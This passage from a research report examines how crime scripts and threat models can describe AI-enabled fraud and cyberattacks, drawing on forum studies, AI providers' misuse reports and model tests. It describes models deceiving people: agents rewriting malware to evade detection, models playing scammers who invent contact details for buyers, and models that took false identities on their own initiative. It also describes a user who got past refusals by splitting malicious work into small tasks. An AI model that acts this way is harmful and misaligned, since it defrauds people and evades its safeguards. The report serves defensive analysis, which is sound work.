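Yₜ is the number of reports at time t, and Tₜ is the time since the study period began. Dₜ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it, and Pₜ is the time since the release. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards, and εₜ is what the model leaves unexplained. If reports were rising by 100 a week before the release, jumped by 500 when it happened, and then rose by 150 a week, β₂ would be 500 and β₃ would be 50.

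Hughes and colleagues say the study found an increase in these measures. The method can show that something changed around a certain date, but not that ChatGPT caused the change. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month, for example, which could have affected both scams and people's readiness to report them. More people may also have heard of the databases and started using them. Luu and Samuel note that a comparison series helps to rule out other explanations. The best comparison would be a type of online crime that language models cannot help with, because if that rose too, ChatGPT would be a less likely cause.

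The result also depends on which crime a researcher counts, since the FBI's phishing figures for 2023 showed no such rise. The increase in the two databases justifies a closer look at what criminals were doing, but it is poor evidence of how many were using AI.

### What AI companies can see

Early catalogues of misuse relied on publicly reported incidents. Google DeepMind's 2024 taxonomy sorted about 200 of them, from 2023 and early 2024, and found that most needed little technical skill. It covers misuse of an older generation of models and omits incidents that nobody reported. AI companies have more direct evidence because they have records of users' requests.

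Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to classify what each user had asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to do. Claude mostly helped with the early stages of an attack. About 69% of the users used it to develop tools, usually malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

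Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

That goes further than their figures support. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and the score does not measure whether attacks succeeded. They also did not know what the same people could have done without Claude, so they could not measure uplift directly. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they selected these 832 accounts from a larger set because the accounts had enough detail to study. Such a sample can show what attackers do with Claude,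 but not how many attackers there are.

The user with the maximum score was a group that ran an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group, which Dupont and colleagues describe as Chinese and state-sponsored, broke into government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries. It connected Claude to freely available security-testing programs and had it work through most of the scenes of an intrusion, with Claude deciding what to do next as it went. These scenes were researching the target, getting in, moving through the network and taking data.

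The group used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than some low-risk ones. A script that only listed the steps would not have distinguished the group from these users. Its campaign differed in how much Claude did on its own, so a script of AI-assisted crime has to record who or what carries out each step.

The campaign did not necessarily run smoothly, despite its maximum score. Dupont and colleagues note that Claude's hallucinations (confident false statements) made the attackers less effective, and Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that this kind of attack often failed. Those objections are now a year old. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company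 investigated. It describes two operations in enough detail to place them in a script.

| Scene | Suspected Russian espionage group | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Used AI to study email systems and build lists of targets | Searched 1.8 million phone apps for credentials left in the code |
| Entry | Used AI to set up and run phishing that gave access to email accounts | Used stolen credentials to get into companies' systems |
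| Doing | Used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data | Copied customer records, then reached the data of companies that were customers of the first victim |
| Aftermath | Studied stolen software to learn how a military drone's vision system worked | Threatened to publish the data unless the victim paid |

People in the Russian group chose the targets and refined the system as needed. AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, did much of the remaining work. The group automated what Cornish calls displacement by having the agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite and retest it until it was no longer detected.

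The extortion cases show how little time a defender may have. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A script that lists only the order of the scenes would leave out this timing. If a bank or software company needs a day to respond to an alert, a measure at the "doing" scene may come too late.

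Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical misuse. It picked the most notable and novel ones, so they are better evidence of what offenders can now do than of what most of them do. The company also has an interest in how the public sees its models and its ability to police them, though it reports failures of its safeguards.

The fraud in providers' reports looks less dramatic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam in which scammers made contact by replying to posts about golf from American men in their forties who worked in medicine. Other scams used text messages, fake job offers or advertisements. In each case, the scammers used ChatGPT to try to make their messages more engaging and less foreign-sounding. They apparently preferred plausible openings to the absurd ones Herley studied, as one would expect if AI has made conversation less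 work.

Some users also gave the companies something close to an offender's account. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running an online influence operation who asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports. Anthropic found that a local Chinese state security bureau had turned its method for monitoring dissidents abroad into a manual for colleagues. Nobody wrote these documents for criminologists. A manual has to include the routine steps that people forget to mention in interviews. A work report is less trustworthy because its author may be trying to impress a superior.

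Providers can also see some of the failed attempts that Cornish wanted scripts to include. In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance malware. Its safeguards worked less well when he split the job into small, ordinary web development tasks. A designer can see from these records what the offender tried next, at least while he kept using the same product.

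### What leaves no record

A provider cannot see what an offender does on other services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different points in an operation. If a user goes silent after a refused request, the company cannot tell whether he gave up or switched to a rival's chatbot. Forums are more helpful here because members openly discuss which model to try next and whether to run one on their own computers.

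Account names can mislead too. The extortionists stole a victim's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Until someone noticed, the provider's records would have linked those attacks to the victim's account.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap in these records. Someone who uses one privately and never posts about it appears neither on a forum nor in a provider's records. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning his account ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the system. Anthropic knew about the system only because he had used Claude to build it.

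Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) says that open-weight models are now good enough for people to delegate engineering work to them. Forum members in 2025 often dismissed these models as too weak for serious work, but that judgment may no longer hold. As the models improve, offenders who want privacy lose less capability by leaving commercial products, and providers' records will probably cover a smaller share of misuse. Police can still recover models and files from computers they seize, but usually only after the crime.

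Dupont and colleagues point out that police and security analysts join forums under false names and have to post regularly to keep their cover, so some of the "criminals" in a sample are not criminals. Interviewers can question a suspected impostor. They can also ask why someone chose a method or gave it up, whereas a forum researcher has to hope that another member asks. However, forum members have no reason to make their answers fit a researcher's theory, and they post at the time of the events, so their accounts depend less on memory than the burglars' did.

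### How fast offenders are adopting AI

The studies seem to disagree widely about adoption until one compares whom they observed, and when.

| Source | Period | People observed | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with scam compound workers | Late 2024 onwards | People who write to victims all day | Daily, by everyone interviewed |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | Members of 21 cybercrime forums | Mostly experiments |
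| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | Members of a wider range of cybercrime forums | Patchy, and greatest in schemes already automated |
| Protect Children's survey | June 2025 to January 2026 | People searching for CSAM on the dark web | 10% said they had created AI-CSAM |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Banned users of Claude | Mostly preparation, with more use inside networks later |
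| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | The company's most notable cases | AI carried out or directed most of the operations |

Offenders adopted AI fastest where the model's output, such as a message in good English or an image, was most of what they needed. They adopted it more slowly where they already had cheap alternatives or where a mistake could ruin the job. This pattern is broadly consistent across the forums, interviews and providers' records.

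Much of the remaining difference between accounts comes from when they were written. Sophos reported scepticism on the forums in 2023, and its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found only a slight shift a year later. By July 2026, Sophos' casework showed attackers using AI to move faster through familiar operations, with limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) describes one case in which an attacker put 12 AI agents inside a victim's network. Within days, the agents had written and tested 80 modules for exploiting weaknesses and 70 ways to avoid detection. The forum members who said in early 2025 that AI could not write dependable malware may have been right at the time, but a threat modeller should not rely on their opinion now.

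The sources still disagree about how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills. In support of Anthropic's view, Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = .28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. But they included only banned users whose malicious activity they could describe in detail. Beginners who made no progress would be less likely to appear in that sample, and they are the most likely to complain on a forum.

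Following the same beginners over time would help settle this. A provider could take users whose first malicious requests showed little skill, including those who soon gave up, and count how many later produced something that worked. Researchers could do the same with new forum members, although they would lose track of anyone who learned enough to stop asking questions in public.

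## Using crime scripts to test AI models and find where to intervene

In business email compromise, a scammer emails someone who handles an organisation's money, pretends to be their boss and asks for an urgent payment. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, published a crime script of this fraud in 2026 to work out which steps AI speeds up and where someone could intervene. The script started from a real attempt on a community sports club. The email asked for a small sum and gave a plausible excuse, but its tone was slightly wrong, and the treasurer became suspicious.

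Scammers used to research each target by hand. They had to find an organisation, choose whom to impersonate and think of a convincing reason for the payment, so they mostly went after larger businesses. AI can automate that work, which is why Talos expects the fraud to shift from a few rich targets to many small ones.

| Steps in the script | What AI does for the scammer | How someone could intervene |
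|---|---|---|
| 1–4: Research and preparation | Finds targets and gathers details quickly | Defenders publish profiles of invented organisations and block anyone who writes to them |
| 5: Writing the message | Fits the request to the organisation | AI providers look for users who repeatedly research organisations and write such requests |
| 6: Sending it | No direct help in Talos's account | Email services slow down or block accounts that behave oddly or send too much |
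| 7: The victim's decision | No direct help beyond a more credible message | The organisation insists on a verified purchase order and a delay before payment |

The invented organisations are a trap for automated research. A human scammer might notice that a club has no fixtures or members, but a program that contacts thousands of treasurers may not detect this. Few people have an honest reason to write to an invented treasurer, although some of the messages will probably come from salespeople.

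Talos thinks the best point to stop the fraud is when the scammer sends the emails. This is plausible, because an email service can see how an account behaves towards many recipients, whereas the treasurer sees one message. But Cisco sells email security, and Dehghanniri's experiment with the cash-machine recording suggests that people notice the steps that suit their purpose. Talos also imagined its script instead of assembling it from cases or offender accounts, and did not test any of the measures. Its list of places to intervene stops at the victim, although a bank could still freeze the payment while the scammer hurries to launder the money, which is the last step in Talos's own description of the fraud.

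### Kill chains and catalogues of techniques

Security teams had methods for breaking an attack into parts long before Talos borrowed the crime script. These methods were designed to describe different things.

| Method | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Kill Chain | The stages of an intrusion, in a fixed order | Fraud that needs no malware, and what happens to the money |
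| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' goals and methods, as seen in real attacks on computer networks | A fixed order, and most of what happens outside the network |
| MITRE Fight Fraud Framework | The same for online financial fraud, including how offenders turn what they steal into money | Anything a financial institution cannot see |
| Crime script | One type of crime in order, with its people, tools, places and decisions | Agreed names for methods, and usually the technical detail |

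Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin developed the Cyber Kill Chain at the defence company Lockheed Martin and described it in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were worried about well-resourced groups that spent years breaking into networks for valuable secrets. The chain's seven stages, as listed in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), are reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

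The email to the sports club fits this scheme badly. The scammer researched the club and delivered a message, but did not need to exploit a weakness in its computers, install anything on them or control them remotely. An analyst would have to leave most of the middle stages empty and put everything about the money under "actions on objectives". Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák (2022), in *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs*, note that critics have often complained that the chain focuses on malware and fits phishing poorly. One of them, Paul Pols, proposed a version with 18 phases.

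ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the catalogue sorts this behaviour into tactics, which are short-term goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. Because each technique needs evidence that attackers have used it, the catalogue is more reliable than an analyst's imagination, but it can include a new method only after somebody has seen it.

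Strom and colleagues also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Honest employees use some of its techniques every day, such as looking up a computer's network settings, and a security team that raised an alarm each time would soon start ignoring the alarms. Crime scripts have the same problem because they include lawful steps, but the surrounding scenes may help show which ones matter. For example, looking up a treasurer's name and opening an email account are innocent on their own, but not when they are preparation for impersonating her chairman.

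ATT&CK covers how outsiders break into networks and what they do there, so it leaves gaps for fraud. In April 2026, MITRE (2026) released the Fight Fraud Framework, developed with banks and other companies. According to SecurityWeek, MITRE created it because success in fraud "depends on moving and extracting value, not just gaining access". The framework therefore adds two tactics: positioning, in which the offender prepares an account or transaction after getting in, and monetisation, in which the offender turns stolen assets into usable money.

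In *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) include a technique only if a financial institution can see its effects. That suits a tool for banks, but a bank sees the transfer at the end of a romance scam and very little of the courtship. The framework also does not put its tactics in sequence, and not every fraud includes all of them.

A crime script can cover the scammer's courtship of the victim, the transfer of money and what the scammer does with it, but it has no standard vocabulary, and different analysts may record different steps. Talos compares ATT&CK's techniques to building blocks and a crime script to an artist's impression of the finished building. The comparison fairly describes Talos's own seven-step script, but Cornish wanted scripts detailed enough to suggest where to put a ticket barrier. An analyst could write the script first,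 to identify which companies and people could intervene, and then use catalogues such as ATT&CK to describe the technical steps in terms that other security teams recognise.

### What makes a small victim worth attacking

Talos's prediction about small victims follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an attempt costs C, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it succeeds. On average, an attempt pays when

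p × G > C

The break-even sum, below which targeting a victim is not worthwhile, is therefore C / p. In an invented example, a scammer spends £200 on each attempt, mostly in time, and one attempt in 200 succeeds (0.5%), so the break-even sum is £200 / 0.005, or £40,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to £2 and the success rate stays the same, the break-even sum falls to £400. A drop like this could suddenly make a sports club a target, even if the club is no richer or more careless than before.

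The AI also doesn't have to be very good. If automated emails worked only half as often as careful handmade ones, the break-even sum would still be only £800. The scammer would need £40,000 again only if automated emails worked a hundredth as often. A test that compares an AI-written email with a skilled scammer's best effort can therefore miss most of the danger, because a worse email may still be more profitable.

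### Getting the money out

This arithmetic leaves out what happens after the victim agrees to pay. In *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023) compared 19 studies of how people commit online fraud and related crimes. These included phishing, romance scams, investment fraud and ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. Contact with the victim, recruited "enablers" and money mules were common across the scripts.

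An enabler is someone outside the core group who provides a service, such as a programmer, a bank employee who leaks customers' details or a postal worker who intercepts letters. A money mule receives stolen money in a bank account and passes it on. Without mules, the victim's payment would go straight to the offender, whom the bank or police could then identify.

One script in the review describes phishing in the Netherlands and has two tracks. In one, offenders steal victims' bank cards and withdraw cash. In the other, they recruit mules, transfer victims' money to the mules' accounts and withdraw it. A language model could write the messages in both tracks, but somebody still has to collect the card or provide the account, and somebody has to go to the cash machine.

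The cost of a mule changes the break-even sum. Suppose the scammer pays a fixed fee F for an account each time a victim pays, and the mule also keeps a share m of the money. The smallest sum worth pursuing becomes

(C / p + F) / (1 − m)

The table uses the same 0.5% success rate, with an invented fee of £600 and a share of 20%.

| Cost of one attempt | Break-even sum without a mule | Break-even sum with a mule |
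|---|---|---|
| £200 | £40,000 | £50,750 |
| £2 | £400 | £1,250 |
| 2p | £4 | £755 |

Once the scammer has to pay a mule, a club that might lose £500 is no longer worth attacking at £2 an attempt. Making attempts a hundred times cheaper again hardly helps, because the mule accounts for nearly all the cost. Even if attempts were free, the break-even sum would be £750. Past a certain point, better AI for writing emails makes little difference to this fraud, but a bank can still have a large effect by making mule accounts more expensive.

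The supply of mules can matter more than their price. Suppose AI lets a scammer make 20,000 attempts a month instead of 200. At the same success rate, the number of victims willing to pay rises from one to 100. But if the scammer can find only ten mule accounts a month, and banks close each after one payment, at most ten payments get through. The hundredfold increase in attempts then produces at most a tenfold increase in completed payments. The scammer would also keep those ten accounts for the largest payments, which would still give small clubs some protection.

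How far this holds depends on whether mules are hard to replace. Leclerc and Morgenthaler do not report how many of the 19 studies included mules, and many of those studies described only a few stages of the crime. The review's main search ended in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and they knew of no script for laundering money through cryptocurrency or gift cards, though both methods were already common. A scammer whose victims pay in cryptocurrency may not need a mule's bank account.

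Mules were still in demand in 2026, however. AAP's *Too good to be true* reports that criminal groups were recruiting them on social media, in chat apps and on university campuses, and offering several hundred dollars for the use of an account. AI might reduce the work of recruiting mules too, since part of that work is writing persuasive messages to strangers. A threat model should therefore cover AI's effect on every scene, including recruitment, and not only on those up to the victim's payment.

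*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the levels of cyber capability that developers have said would make a model too risky without further protection. One of Meta's is the ability to automate a long scam from start to finish, including moving the money, for much less than criminals would pay for the same services on the black market. This describes the fraud better than a test of letter-writing does, because it covers the later steps and the price of the alternatives.

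The review is less useful for prevention. Leclerc and Morgenthaler suggest warning students about becoming mules, training bank staff to recognise recruiters and rewarding people who help stop a fraud. They give no evidence that any of these measures works, and they found that very few of the studies had examined preventive measures.

### When one step depends on another

An analyst might arrive at the 0.5% success rate by estimating that half of all organisations' email filters would let the message through, that one treasurer in ten would agree to pay, and that one such payment in ten would get past the bank. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%. This is right only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more or less likely.

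Organisations with poor email filters probably also have poor checks on payments. Suppose half of them are careless and half are careful.

| Chance of success | Careless organisations | Careful organisations | All organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The treasurer agrees to pay | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| The payment goes through | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| All three | 3.2% | 0.001% | 1.6% |

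The average for each step is the same as before, but the scam now succeeds more than three times as often, because the same organisations fail at every step. Ignoring the cost of mules, the break-even sum at £2 an attempt falls from £400 to about £123. Dependence between steps can also make the scam succeed less often, for example if the urgency that persuades a treasurer makes the bank suspicious.

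The correct calculation uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this. The analyst draws the factors that affect a crime, connects those that influence one another and gives each a probability that depends on the factors leading to it. The network could then represent how an organisation's carelessness affects all three steps. This method makes the analyst's assumptions visible and lets the analyst revise them as new evidence arrives, but somebody still has to supply the numbers, and few crime scripts contain any.

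### The AI Security Institute's fraud tests

In a study that the AI Security Institute released in February 2026, Mai and colleagues used their six-stage script of fraud to test 14 language models on three frauds: romance scams, identity theft, and the impersonation of a chief executive. The last is much the same crime as the one Talos scripted.

For each fraud, they imagined three types of offender: a lone offender with few technical skills, a lone offender who knew about programming or security, and an organised group. This gave nine scenarios. In each scenario, they asked a model 12 fixed questions in a single conversation, with two questions for each stage, the second a request for more detail. They varied the wording and the models' settings to produce 20,088 evaluations, and ran each one five times because a model can give different answers to the same question.

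Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from one to six on two scales. "Actionability" measured how ready the answer was to use in a fraud. A refusal scored one, generic information two, a draft that needed more work three, and material ready to use four. Tools that could carry out parts of the fraud themselves scored five or six. "Information access" measured how far the answer went beyond what a basic web search would find.

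| Share of responses | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| All models, two or below | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, four or above | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Models with safeguards removed, four or above | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Most answers would therefore have been of little use to a fraudster. Two of the 14 models were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards, and these gave ready-to-use material about four times as often as the models did overall. The gap between models with and without safeguards is wider than that, because the overall rate of 5.6% includes both. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher, which also suggests that safeguards mattered more than ability.

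The models still showed traces of their safeguards after these were removed. When Mai and colleagues asked one of them for false life stories for dating profiles, it supplied them but also advised the user to be honest and not invent a persona. The models' help with crime also fell short of an expert's. Even at its most helpful, the highest-scoring model averaged only a little over three on actionability. That model was small for its time, so a newer open-weight model without safeguards might do much better.

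Mai and colleagues tested some of the 14 models at several levels of reasoning, so the overall percentages are not a simple average across models. More than half of the settings they list belong to five versions of Anthropic's Claude, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the least usable help of all. Offenders choose among models and need only one that works, so if each setting had about the same number of runs, as the totals suggest, the 88.5% understates the help a fraudster could have found.

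The type of offender had very little effect on the scores. Mai and colleagues conclude that models respond mainly to what a user asks for, not to how skilled the user seems. AI may still help beginners and experts to different degrees, because the scores describe the answer and not what the person could do with it. An expert may be able to use a rough draft that a beginner could not. Models also gave more help when requests did not reveal a criminal purpose.

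### What the test could not measure

Police and policy officials checked the test, but offenders didn't, so it measured how well models answer the questions officials expect a fraudster to ask. The scam compound workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed needed help with the conversation, not advice on how to plan a fraud. A model that refuses to explain how a romance scam works might still write the next message to a victim.

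The six stages also have no separate stage for receiving and laundering the money, although the Australian review had found money mules in several kinds of fraud. Mai and colleagues built their questions around the stages, but their statistical analysis compares models, frauds, offenders and wording, not stages, so it doesn't show whether the models helped more with choosing victims, say, than with avoiding detection. That comparison would be the most useful for deciding where to intervene. Their data should make it possible, but they share their prompts only with verified researchers.

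No one attempted the same tasks with an ordinary search engine either. The experts judged for themselves what a web search would find, so the study can show that an answer looked useful but not how much uplift it gave. The scoring seems reasonable. On actionability, GPT-4.1's agreement with human experts was .72, where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with one another was .85.

The fixed questions made it easy to compare models, but a real user can rephrase a refused request or ask about the vague part of an answer. The study therefore probably understates what a persistent fraudster could get. It also covered only text, whereas many reports of AI fraud involve false images and video. Its newest models dated from 2025 and were mostly limited to answering questions. By the end of 2026, models could do much more of the work themselves.

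### Models that play the scammer

Squire (2026), a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested whether they would in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. Ten current models each played the seller in a common scam on online marketplaces, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, which made 1,200 across all ten models.

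The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both sides of all the conversations cost about $18, or 2.5 cents for each $35 or $70 fee paid. The models differed a great deal, as the selection below shows.

| Model (120 conversations each) | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or nothing settled |
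|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that counted only refusals would rate Claude Opus 5.5 as almost as unsafe as GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, although the buyer lost money less than a third as often with Opus. Opus usually stayed in the conversation but let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived. Squire therefore argues that tests of fraud should measure what happens to the victim's money. A criminologist would judge a preventive measure such as a ticket barrier in the same way, by whether passengers keep their phones more than by whether it stops muggers.

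The 61% is not a clear measure of willingness to defraud, however, because Squire's instructions told the seller to get the buyer to pay in advance but did not mention that the furniture would never arrive. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that it did intend to deliver, Squire treated this as an invented excuse, but nothing in the instructions contradicted it. A clearer sign is that in 133 (28%) of the 472 conversations where the seller recognised a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, it took the money anyway. For a scammer, though, it hardly matters whether the model knows it is helping with fraud, since he has no reason to tell it that he is lying.

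The buyers were also models, which were told that they wanted the furniture and what would persuade them to pay, so the 61% can't be used in the break-even formula as the chance of deceiving a person. The cost is more informative. For four of the ten models, the seller's side cost less than half a cent per payment, so the conversation is no longer an important expense. But a working scam also needs a marketplace account that survives moderation and a way to move the money, and Squire tested neither.

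Mai and colleagues and Squire tested different things, so their results can't show whether safeguards against fraud weakened between February and November. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a would-be fraudster the least help of the 14 models Mai and colleagues tested, while buyers paid its successor, Sonnet 5.5, in 78 of 120 conversations in Squire's test. But Mai and colleagues asked for advice and materials, often for an openly criminal purpose, whereas Squire gave the model an ordinary-looking job that Sonnet 4.5 might also have taken. To measure a change over time, researchers would have to give the old questions to the new models or the furniture job to the old ones.

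The newer results do show that a test of advice misses much of what models can now contribute to a fraud. The AI Security Institute's own work also supports this. In August 2026, ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported the institute's finding that models from two companies had adopted false identities and deceived people on their own initiative. The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests* identified the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These were tests of cyberattacks, not fraud, but falsifying an identity is one of the six stages in Mai and colleagues' script. In February, the institute had tested whether a model would help a person falsify an identity, whereas in these tests the models did so themselves.

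Squire's results also suggest where to intervene. When the seller did not refuse or break off to warn the buyer, three of the four kinds of buyer paid between 87% and 92% of the time. The guarded buyer, who wanted to know how to find the seller again, paid only 21% of the time. Some models invented a name or a phone number to satisfy this buyer. Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer a number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all of them.

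Warnings did not always work. In one conversation, Muse Spark stopped to warn the buyer that this was a common scam. The buyer, also Muse Spark, treated the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions and paid anyway. People who let AI agents shop for them could lose money in the same way.

The marketplace can verify a seller's identity before the seller posts anything, which a buyer cannot do by asking in the chat. It could also hold the delivery fee until the furniture arrives. Some scammers would try to move the conversation or the payment elsewhere, but that would at least give the buyer a reason to be suspicious. For scammers who stayed on the marketplace, it would no longer matter which model they used or whether it refused to write false messages.

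## Whether these methods predict new kinds of misuse

Romance scams, emails from a fake boss and sales of furniture that never arrives are older than generative AI, so anyone testing a model on them can start from real cases. A threat modeller also has to think about crimes that nobody has committed yet, or that only a few people have tried. These crimes have no police files and few, if any, experienced offenders to interview.

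### Scripts of crimes that have not happened

Researchers can describe an imagined crime to offenders and ask what they would do. Cornish advised making the setting as specific as a real one, but warned that even then the answers would not show the detail, improvisation and mistakes of an actual crime. His warning applies even more to an analyst who writes a hypothetical script alone.

In one of Cornish's examples, from 1993, British joyriders in a stolen Range Rover used a radio scanner to find police cars and ram them one after another. Cornish thought they had probably bought the scanner to protect themselves during other crimes. Then a police chase left them excited, frightened and resentful. An analyst who recombined the usual steps of joyriding might have listed the scanner as a way to avoid the police, but would probably not have thought of using it to find and attack them.

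Recombining known steps also misses any step that a new technology makes possible. A crime with ten decisions and three options for each has 59,049 possible routes. If AI adds a fourth option to every decision, the number rises to 1,048,576, and about 94% of those routes include at least one new option. Cornish compared recombination to a slot machine, because most combinations do not win. A list of a million routes would contain nearly everything that later happened, but it would be too long to use, so the analyst still has to judge which routes would be worth an offender's effort.

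The case for writing hypothetical scripts anyway is that the alternative is to wait for victims. Dehghanniri (2020), in *Goal driven crime scripting framework*, notes that writing a script by intuition takes little time or data and leaves room for creativity, although the quality is questionable. He proposes that script writers first settle the goals of the people who will use the script, and illustrates this with an invented case of stalking on Facebook. His initial goal is to prevent people from opening accounts under false identities, but this conflicts with the company's wish for easy sign-up and more revenue, so he weakens it to making such accounts harder to open.

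He makes this change before the scripter collects any evidence. The change may be realistic, since a company is unlikely to adopt a measure that drives customers away. But a scripter who imagines a crime for a company should also record the stronger measure, in case a regulator later wants it.

Analysts can reduce the guesswork by reusing steps from scripts of existing crimes. Suppose a fraudster uses AI agents to deceive other people's shopping agents. The fraudster would still need a marketplace account and a way to receive money, and existing fraud scripts cover both. Only the conversation between agents would be new, and Squire's experiment with the furniture scam provides some evidence about that. Analysts could mark each step in the script as seen in a real crime, seen in a test or guessed.

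Experienced offenders can help with the guessed steps if researchers have them act in a simulation rather than describe what they would do. The prisoners who explored virtual streets had never seen those houses, but the computer recorded habits they might not have mentioned in an interview. Researchers could give former fraudsters a simulated marketplace with AI buyers and record what they tried, including what failed. This would capture some of the improvisation and mistakes that Cornish thought hypothetical accounts lacked, though participants would not risk arrest.

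### Offenders who adapt

A script based on real crimes can also fail, because offenders respond to defences. *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?* (Ekblom, 1999) describes the history of safe-cracking as an arms race. Manufacturers adopted a steel that resisted drills and fire. After the First World War, thieves used cutting torches, so manufacturers added layers of copper to carry the heat away. Thieves turned to the locks, then to harder drills, and manufacturers responded each time. Eventually, better alarms left thieves too little time to work, and those who could not get expensive equipment and specialist skills gave up.

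Ekblom and Tilley (2000) give a general reason for this in *Going equipped. Criminology, situational crime prevention and the resourceful offender*. Offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so, and social and technical change alters who has those resources. Displacement is limited in the same way, since a safe-cracker blocked by an alarm could switch to another method only if he had the resources to use it.

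A language model should make displacement easier, because it can help an offender with the second plan as well as the first. For example, suspected Russian spies had agents rewrite malware until security products failed to detect it. But defenders can adapt quickly too, as forum members found when their ways around AI safeguards kept failing.

Different parts of a script go out of date at different speeds. A description of how to get around a particular safeguard may stay accurate for only a few days. Offenders needed somewhere to receive stolen money before ChatGPT existed, and they still do. Threat modellers can therefore predict what an offender will have to achieve in each scene more confidently than how the offender will do it.

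### Newcomers

Cornish expected beginners to have poorly worked-out scripts and experienced offenders to have alternatives ready for the problems they could foresee. A language model can suggest those alternatives to someone who has never committed a crime. But a beginner may not recognise bad advice, and the evidence on how much beginners benefit is still disputed.

This makes it harder to know whom to interview. The experienced hackers who doubted in early 2025 that AI was much use knew their own needs well, but they were a poor source on what AI could do for a beginner. Similarly, interviews with skilled photo editors would have revealed little about the people in Flynn's study who made sexual deepfakes with an ordinary app or website.

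Someone who will commit a first offence next year with help from AI has no criminal experience to describe today, so a volunteer with no criminal record may resemble that person more closely than an experienced offender does. Burglary research gives a little support for asking such volunteers, since students in Texas could tell burgled houses from rejected ones about as well as burglars could. A threat modeller could give volunteers and experienced offenders the same task and look at where their plans differ.

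### What AI agents change

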